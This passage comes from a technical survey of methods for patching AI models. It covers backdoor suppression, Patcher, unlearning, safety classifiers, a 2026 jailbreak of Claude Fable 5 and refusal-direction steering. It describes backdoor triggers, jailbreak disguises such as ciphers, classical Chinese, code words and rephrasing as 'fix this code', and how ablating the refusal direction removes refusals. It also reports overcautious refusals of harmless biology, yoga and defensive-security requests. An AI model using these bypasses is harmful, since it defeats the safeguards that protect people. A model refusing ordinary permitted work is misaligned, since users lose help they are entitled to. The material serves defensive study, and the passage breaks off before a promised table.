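Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To calculate 30 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 17. She asks the program for 30 + 17 and 45 − 17, gets 47 and 28, and asks for their sum, which is 75. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. She repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if the program always gets 30 + 45 wrong.

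A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct predictions are close to a linear function of the inputs. For an input x*, the procedure picks two random points on a line through x*. Suppose they are 6 and 9 units away in the same direction, and the model returns 13 and 19. The prediction rises by 2 per unit, so at x* it should be 1. A backdoor might make the model return 500 at x*, but the procedure never queries the model there. The procedure repeats the calculation with other pairs and takes the median of the results. The attacker can't corrupt most of the random points, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

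Voting over slightly altered copies of an input, as SmoothLLM does, is a weaker defense here because an attacker who plants a backdoor can corrupt the model's behavior on all inputs close to the original, including the copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues cover three classes of functions. Functions in one class take yes-or-no inputs and are sums of parities, each with a substantial weight. A parity depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". This class includes decision trees that reach an answer after only a few questions.

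| Correct answers are close to | How the method gets an answer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | It extends a line through two random points | For an error of at most δ, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | It fits a curve through d + 1 random points on a line | Errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d |
| A sum of parities with substantial weights | It finds the parities by querying the model and estimates their weights from clean data | The model must be wrong on very few inputs |

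These requirements are strict. To get a linear prediction within 1 unit of the right value with 100 inputs, the model must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit. For a three-question decision tree, the model may be wrong on at most one input in 2,304.

The guarantee is that the result hardly depends on which accurate model the supplier delivered. For the numerical methods, the prediction at any input is almost certain to fall within δ of a value the supplier can't influence. For parities, the whole cleaned model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one the supplier had no part in choosing. The predictions are accurate on average, but any one of them may be wrong.

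This is far from a result that covers language models. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region or over all combinations of yes/no values, and prompts are distributed very differently. The methods also need a known relation between the right answer to one input and the right answers to random others. Nobody can work out how a model should respond to the embezzlement question from its responses to random prompts.

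Some structure of this kind is necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the supplied model has no real advantage over training a new one on clean data, which the buyer wanted to avoid. They leave open whether broader classes of functions would work and whether access to the weights would help.

The linear and polynomial methods also leave the backdoor in the weights and change only how the owner queries the model. In the table of aims, this counts as suppressing the backdoor on every input. That is enough for the tax authority, which has no reason to restore the backdoor.

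### Patching a trigger from a single report

For language models, the methods are less rigorous. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) deals with backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. The model declines harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The engineer has the model's weights and one user report, which contains a prompt and the harmful response.

Patcher first looks for the trigger. It calculates how sensitive the probability of the reported response is to a small change in each prompt token's embedding. It then splits the tokens into two groups by sensitivity and treats the more sensitive group as the trigger. In most of the experiments, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2026". On one task, Patcher found 91 to 97 percent of the trigger tokens, depending on the attack, and 82 to 89 percent of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger.

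Next, Patcher fine-tunes the model on 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. It trains the model to give the same refusal to each harmful prompt with and without the suspected trigger, which it inserts at random positions. Two penalties, one on harmless prompts and one on harmful prompts without the trigger, keep the model's next-token probabilities close to their old values.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B under five kinds of backdoor attack. Accuracy is measured on the model's ordinary task, deciding whether a movie review is positive or negative.

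| Method | Harmful responses to triggered requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Fine-tuning on the reported prompt, without the trigger | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| Patcher | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| Patcher without triggered prompts | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| Patcher without the two penalties | 1–5% | 49% |

In all four tasks that Gao and colleagues tried with Llama, Patcher reduced harmful responses to between 0 and 5 percent and lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Finding the trigger was essential, because training on harmful prompts without it barely affected the backdoor. Without the penalties, the model did no better than random guessing on the reviews, much like the classifier WARP repaired without a protected set.

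Gao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method. These attackers moved the trigger around, broke it up with stray symbols or used a type of scenario as the trigger instead, and their attacks succeeded at most 2 percent of the time after the patch. One attack used two independent triggers, and Patcher needed two rounds to remove both. Removing both was easier because the reported prompt contained both triggers. If it had contained only one, the other would probably have survived until someone reported it too.

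The attackers could add training data but couldn't control the training. A backdoor based on signatures would probably defeat Patcher, because teaching a model to refuse one signed prompt doesn't help it recognize the signature on the next. Gao and colleagues also don't report whether further training restores a patched backdoor.

### What Patcher's bounds cover

The loss on a refusal text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that text. A loss of at most d therefore means a probability of at least e^(−d). For a loss of 0.05, the probability is at least 95.1 percent at temperature 1. The loss here is the sum over all tokens in the refusal, whereas many training programs report the average per token. If a refusal has 20 tokens and the average is 0.05, the sum is 1 and the bound drops to 37 percent.

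For a single prompt, this is a point guarantee for a complete response, and it doesn't require a solver. The guarantee also extends to greedy decoding. If the loss is below 0.69, the whole refusal has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half too, so greedy decoding picks them all.

However, the bound that Gao and colleagues prove for Patcher holds only on average over the patching data. That data includes 300 harmful prompts, half of them with the trigger. An average loss of 0.05 over these prompts is a total loss of 15, and in the worst case all of it comes from one prompt. The model would then refuse that prompt with the required text only about three times in ten million, although the average probability across the prompts would still be above 95.1 percent. The engineer can rule this out by checking the loss on each prompt.

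She can't rule out a wrong trigger in the same way. If Patcher selected the wrong tokens, the bound would still hold, but it would cover prompts that never activated the backdoor.

A similar bound limits the side effects. If the penalty is at most 0.1 on average and every response has at least 20 tokens, the next-token probabilities shift by at most 5 percentage points on average, again only over the patching data.

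### What certified unlearning promises

Unlearning methods start from the training data instead of a trigger. They were originally meant to protect privacy. If someone asks a company to delete their records, a model trained on those records should become like one trained without them. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) made this precise. Training can involve random choices, so the same data can produce different models. The definition requires any outcome to be at most e^ε times as likely under unlearning as under retraining without the data, and vice versa.

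Unlike the guarantees for repairs, this one holds even against people who have the weights. Whatever they try to do with the unlearned model, including by training it further, they are at most e^ε times as likely to succeed as they would be with a model never trained on the data. For ε = 0.1, they are at most 10.5 percent more likely to succeed.

But the certificate covers only the removal of data, and the engineer wants to remove an ability. Suppose she has the model unlearn a forum post about fake expense reports. A model trained without this post would learn the same trick from other pages or work it out from general knowledge of accounting. If that model were certain to have the ability, the certificate would even require the unlearned model to have it with at least 90.5 percent probability. To remove the ability, she would have to identify every text that contributes to it.

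Guo and colleagues propose a method with a proof for linear models, such as a final classification layer on top of fixed features. The proof relies on a convex training objective, which a language model doesn't have.

### Whether removed knowledge returns

The usual unlearning methods for language models have no such certificate. They train a model to do badly on questions about a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading methods within 16 steps.

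When fine-tuning quickly restores unlearned knowledge, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) separated these explanations in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which the models couldn't infer from the retraining. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so the unlearning had suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

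Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a guaranteed repair. An edit to one layer would probably do no better, since it leaves even more of the network unchanged.

### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, without texts related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. Their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had retrieved it.

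Filtering seems to work less well against skills than against facts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

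| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

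One likely reason is that exploiting software flaws draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Another may be that Moonshot filtered the data too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which is further training of a finished base model. Any hacking knowledge that K3 had learned from its original data was therefore already in the weights. The same problem arises whenever a developer discovers a harmful ability in a finished model, because filtering can then help only if the developer repeats the training that produced the ability.

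## Patching by fine-tuning, weight editing and safety classifiers

Developers rarely repeat a model's training to fix a single failure. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) says that major new versions usually come out once or twice a year. Between versions, developers patch the model, or a safety classifier that runs beside it, until the failure disappears in tests. They don't prove anything about the patched system, so a patch has to be judged by four measurements: how often the reported failure still occurs, how often unseen variants of it occur, how many harmless requests the system now refuses, and whether earlier patches still hold.

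### How developers patch a reported failure

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety classifier for chatbots. For example, users might discover that a chatbot explains embezzlement when asked in classical Chinese, one of the disguises that got past Sangfor's classifier.

1. Staff confirm the failure, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.
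2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. They work out the rewriting rules behind the disguise and apply them to requests that Sangfor has already labeled. Harmless questions also appear in classical Chinese, so the classifier doesn't learn to flag the style itself.
3. The current classifier judges every example eight times. The program keeps all those it gets wrong even once or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
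4. The program trains a new classifier from the original base model, using the examples kept in this round and in all earlier rounds.
5. The new classifier goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise the program trains it further or generates new examples. After two failures, people take over.

The score in the last step is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the classifier misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. A classifier that flags 90 of 100 harmful requests, along with 10 harmless ones, has an F1 of 90.

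One round takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the program dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples handle poorly.

### Training the model to refuse

The same kind of examples can train the chatbot itself. Each pairs a prompt x with the response y that the model should give, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it isn't. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower

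L(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This sums the negative logarithm of each token's probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it, over all tokens in all examples. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.01 after the embezzlement question, it adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

In a guaranteed repair, each requirement is an inequality that must hold. Fine-tuning instead adds all the requirements into one loss, so training can leave one prompt unfixed if it does well enough on the others. The harmless examples serve the same purpose as a protected set, but they are also just terms in the loss, so correct behavior on each of them isn't guaranteed.

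Many developers add a second stage that also uses the bad response. Arif and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers

−log σ(β[log(p_θ(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a setting, 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from 10 to 80 percent and lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 60 to 6 percent. The expression in square brackets rises from 0 to 4.4, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

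Arif and colleagues found that the first stage alone made models only slightly safer, while DPO alone made the models' text worse. They combined the two and discarded pairs of responses in which the preferred one was unsafe or barely safer than the other. They chose which pairs to discard using scores from an automatic harm oracle, so any errors in those scores affect the training data.

Arif and colleagues' patch consists of 50 trained vectors that the system puts before every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vectors act like an instruction, but they don't correspond to words a user could type. For Llama-2-7B, this adds 0.003 percent more parameters. Arif and colleagues report safety gains comparable to LoRA's with about 200 times fewer trained parameters, and the toxicity patch also worked on a second set of prompts. A vendor can send customers such a patch as a small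 file, but customers can easily leave it out.

Rewriting the system prompt takes even fewer resources. In *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, Tang, Pitis and McIlraith delete each instruction in turn and measure how the deletion changes the probability of a safe response relative to an unsafe one. They then remove instructions that raise the risk, such as a demand for urgency, and add protective ones. These edits widened the gap between the probabilities of safe and unsafe responses in all five test cases, which used a small Llama model. But they repeated the analysis for each new user request, so the results don't show that one repaired prompt would work for unseen requests. Defenses based on protective wording also did badly against the adaptive attacks described earlier.

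### Editing weights without a proof

Weight editing replaces training with a short calculation. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W. For the harmful prompt it receives the vector k and returns Wk, and the engineer has found another output, v, that would make the later layers produce a safe response. The smallest edit that gives this output adds the matrix

(v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

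to W. This is the earlier formula for the "Sorry" row, applied to a whole layer at once. It has the same side effect, because the output for any other input k′ changes by (v − Wk)(k · k′)/‖k‖².

To avoid this, the engineer can replace k in the formula with k⊥, the part of k at right angles to the inputs she wants to protect. In the earlier two-token example, the harmful prompt had the vector (1, 2) and the harmless one (2, 1). If these were inputs to a middle layer, k⊥ would be (−0.6, 1.2). An edit along this direction doesn't change the output for (2, 1), but it has to be 1.67 times as large to have the same effect on (1, 2). Protecting more inputs leaves less of k, so the edit has to be larger.

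AlphaEdit, the method behind FORGE-NS, works on this principle. The calculation guarantees only what one layer returns for one input. The later layers are nonlinear and the next token brings a new input, so the response isn't guaranteed, and the engineer still has to run the model to see whether the edit worked.

In the tests described earlier, FORGE-NS greatly reduced gender bias, but its side effects on ordinary text ranged from almost none to a 20 percent rise in perplexity. Later fine-tuning also tends to undo edits of this kind, which is a serious problem for a developer who patches repeatedly.

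### Retraining a safety classifier from a few examples

A developer who retrains a separate classifier doesn't risk damaging the chatbot's abilities, and can undo a bad patch by restoring the old version. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested how few examples such a patch needs. They took one successful prompt from each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, about other harmful subjects. They then used the imitations, along with ordinary queries, to retrain Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that reads prompts.

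The success rate of new prompts using the same strategies fell by an average of 99.6 percent across three protected models. For unseen variants of the strategies, it fell by 93.6 percent. One strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet) or in ASCII codes, and its variant used Morse code. Text-pattern filters also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

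Refusals of ordinary queries hardly increased, partly because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been and trained the classifier on queries from the same collection they used for the test. They chose the variants in advance, and an attacker who could study the retrained classifier might do much better.

A patching program can only fix failures that people or software detect. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard detected 50 percent of jailbreaks based on a template, 20 percent of those hidden in program code, and 12 percent of those in Base64, a common text encoding. AdaptiveGuard's own classifier retrains itself when incoming prompts look unusual. Ming and colleagues tested it on false claims about territorial sovereignty, which look like ordinary text. The claims never triggered retraining, and the classifier's F1 stayed at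 18.8. At Sangfor, people decide what counts as a new threat, with help from customers' complaints and a program that looks for clusters of unfamiliar traffic.

Sangfor's results are unusually informative because Ming and colleagues retested every threat after every patch. The table gives F1 scores, listing the threats in the order Sangfor patched them.

| Threat | Original classifier | Just before its own patch | Just after | After all six patches |
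|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each patch fixed the threat it targeted, and later patches hardly weakened that fix. No threat's score fell more than 1.4 points below its level just after its own patch, although the release rule would have allowed a loss of 5 points in every round. The fixes probably lasted because each version was trained on the examples from all earlier rounds.

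The patches helped much less against threats that Sangfor had not yet patched. Five patches for other threats raised the score on mathematical symbols by 10.7 points, and the patch for mathematical symbols itself added another 28.3. In one round, extra training aimed at known threats lowered this score from 73.2 to 68.7.

The classifier handled different versions of the same disguise more easily. Ming and colleagues recreated a published attack for each of the three disguises, and after all six patches the classifier scored 92.4–97.1 on these attacks, up from 71.5–82.2. These tests were also set in advance.

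Patching also reduced false alarms. The original classifier flagged 66.9 percent of the harmless role-play requests in the test, and the patched one flagged 1.7 percent. For gambling, the share of harmless requests flagged fell from 17.8 to 1.5 percent, while detection of harmful requests rose from 42.6 to 98.9 percent. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original. A patch can therefore catch more harmful requests without flagging more harmless ones, at least when the old classifier judged both badly and the developer can write examples that separate them.

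### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can also train a classifier against attacks that nobody has reported yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write a "constitution", which lists harmful kinds of content, such as how to purify a restricted chemical, and harmless kinds, such as high-school chemistry. Language models write examples of each kind, then translate and paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. To cover a new kind of harm, staff change the list and regenerate the data.

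One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the response as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by a safety classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One apparent success came from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

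The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, had tolerable side effects. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. In automated tests with unseen jailbreaks, the model refused more than 95 percent of attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks had tested the prototype, not this later version.

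Later attacks exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a harmful question into pieces, scattered them through a computer program, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model write in code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", which a classifier given only the response couldn't interpret. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that reads the response together with the request.

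They also reduced the computation it needs. In the final system, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's hidden states, checks every conversation with almost no added computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

To train the probe, Cunningham and colleagues had to change the usual objective so that it gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. Suppose two responses open with the same harmless paragraph about travel expenses, then one explains how to fake receipts and the other how to file them. Ordinary training labels the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe toward a score of 50 percent on innocent text. With the new weighting, the probe can keep its score low until the responses diverge.

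In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious bypasses | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
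| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had one serious bypass in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. One bypass is too few to support Cunningham and colleagues' description of it as the most robust system they tested. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 bypasses on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate.

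The bounty program also missed some attacks. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

The reduction in cost and refusals is clearer. The final system refuses about 500 requests in a million. However, it was designed for a narrow subject, and few ordinary users ask anything like a question about nerve agents. A similar system for software flaws might refuse more legitimate requests, because programmers ask about them every day.

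### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, the system passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

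Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they wrote "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that test the fixes, which took several manual steps. Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

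On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, according to PBS. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company objected that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be a reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new frontier model releases. It suspected that no developer can currently offer perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It had aimed to make jailbreaks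 either narrow or very expensive, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks.

The two sides also disagreed about how much harm the bypass could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Haiku 4.5. Security experts made the same argument in an open letter. SC Media reports that they considered the bypass secure code review and not an offensive capability. CyberScoop quotes Senator Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision at all.

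The government's account comes mainly from an unnamed official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but wanted this bypass closed.

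The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the patch fixed and what it cost

Anthropic's patch was a retrained safety classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99 percent of the time, and Anthropic says the responses that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, or for how often the classifier blocks unseen variants of the technique or attacks that earlier versions had blocked. There is therefore much less public evidence for this patch than for Sangfor's, although far more depended on it.

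Anthropic also wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It expects people to find more of them and focuses mainly on how serious they are. On the severity scale Anthropic proposed in July, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest grade, whatever else it does. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would presumably get that grade.

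Moussouris had argued before the patch that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need a model that finds flaws, repairs them and tests the repairs. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that the new classifier confirmed this. Defensive work now triggers the classifier and goes to a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models instead. Most organizations that need the help won't qualify for access to Mythos 5.

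Anthropic's rules partly support her. They list debugging and the repair of simple or already known flaws as benign uses that the classifiers aren't meant to block, and they list writing exploits and finding flaws that other models can't find as uses to block. But a request to "fix this code" can lead to either kind of use, depending on the code and on what the user does with the answer, so the wording alone doesn't distinguish the two users, as with the notary and the impersonator.

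The classifier can only move the boundary between answered and blocked requests. Anthropic deliberately sets that boundary to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request then has to look clearly safe to get an answer, and a jailbreak that shifts the boundary a little exposes mostly harmless material.

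A guaranteed repair would still have required this choice. A repair proven to make the model refuse Amazon's exact prompts would have guaranteed a refusal that many security experts considered a mistake.

Telling users about a block also has a drawback. Fable 5 launched with some additional safeguards that worked without notifying the user. On June 11, in a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic apologized and made them visible. It explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower, with very few false alarms.

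### Bypasses and changes since the return

Several people have claimed other bypasses of Fable 5. Soon after the June release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of responses about explosives, chemistry and other sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the responses came from other models and the rest contained only public information. The company also said that persuading the model to drop a refusal doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

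Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security firm 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and 11 worked before the suspension ended the tests early. 0DIN had counted 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. So Anthropic's safeguards had improved a lot, but some old attacks still worked on the day of release.

Three days after Fable 5 returned, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim of another bypass but called it a rumor. Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed this or any later serious bypass. But the AI4I study described earlier got harmful responses from Fable 5, so the lack of confirmation doesn't mean the safeguards hold.

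The documented changes since July have mostly reduced false alarms. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The system then passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through, but professional work in virology or toxicology still doesn't. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't give a rate.

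Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. According to Anthropic, the new model needed a wider safety margin because it is better at cyberattacks, but its safeguards still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They remain more likely to block a request than those of the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

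## Patching by steering hidden states

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. Each layer passes a hidden state, which is a vector, to the next layer, so a program can intercept it, add a correction and let the later layers continue from the result. To patch a failure to refuse, the engineer needs a correction that makes the model refuse.

### The refusal direction

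Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a correction with a simple calculation. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just after each instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average h on harmful prompts) − (average h on harmless prompts).

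This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. They kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts and added it to the hidden state at every token, in the layer it came from:

h′ = h + r.

With this addition, the models refused even harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the part of each hidden state that lies along r made the models stop refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

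Later work complicates the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

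*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. Each kind has its own direction in the model's hidden states, but steering along any of them produces much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction therefore seems to be enough to make a model refuse more often, though it doesn't capture everything behind a refusal.

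### Steering only some prompts

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) proposes CAST, which adds a refusal vector only when a detector fires, to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. The detector compares the prompt's hidden state with a second vector, computed from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and fires if the similarity passes a threshold. This detector is a small safety classifier and, like other such classifiers, raises some false alarms. CAST's results are also highly sensitive to settings such as the threshold, according to the paper.

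Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the threshold with a correction that depends on the hidden state itself:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix. To find Δ, they first collect hidden states from harmless prompts and compute a projection P that sends all of them to zero. They then fit another matrix so that, after the projection, it turns the hidden states of harmful prompts into the refusal vector r as closely as possible. Δ is the product of the two. FORGE-NS uses the same kind of projection to edit weights.

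Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and all the sampled harmless ones lie along (1, 0). P then keeps only the second coordinate. If the sampled harmful prompt is at (1, 2) and r is (0, 2), the fitted Δ turns any state (x, y) into (0, y). Suppose also that the later layers produce a refusal when the second coordinate is at least 3. The table uses λ = 1.

| Prompt | Hidden state | After adding r | After AlphaSteer |
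|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, sampled | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful, sampled | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Harmful, disguised | (1, 0.1) | (1, 2.1) | (1, 0.2) |
| Harmless, not sampled | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |

AlphaSteer makes the model refuse the sampled harmful prompt and doesn't move the sampled harmless one. It hardly moves the disguised prompt, so the model still answers it. Raising λ to 29 would make the model refuse the disguised prompt, but also the harmless prompt at (2, 1) and any other whose second coordinate is 0.1 or more.

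The algebra guarantees that the sampled harmless states, and all weighted sums of them, stay exactly the same. The model may still not refuse any requests, because the fit to r is approximate and nothing constrains how the later layers respond.

In practice, even the exact part of the method is approximate. When there are more samples than dimensions, the harmless states usually extend in every direction, so an exact projection would leave no direction to steer in. Sheng and colleagues therefore ignore the directions in which the harmless states extend least, and steering along those directions moves the harmless states slightly. They also sample hidden states only at the last token of each prompt, so the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden states of the response that follows.

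They tested AlphaSteer against seven published jailbreaks, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, then the average score on four usefulness benchmarks.

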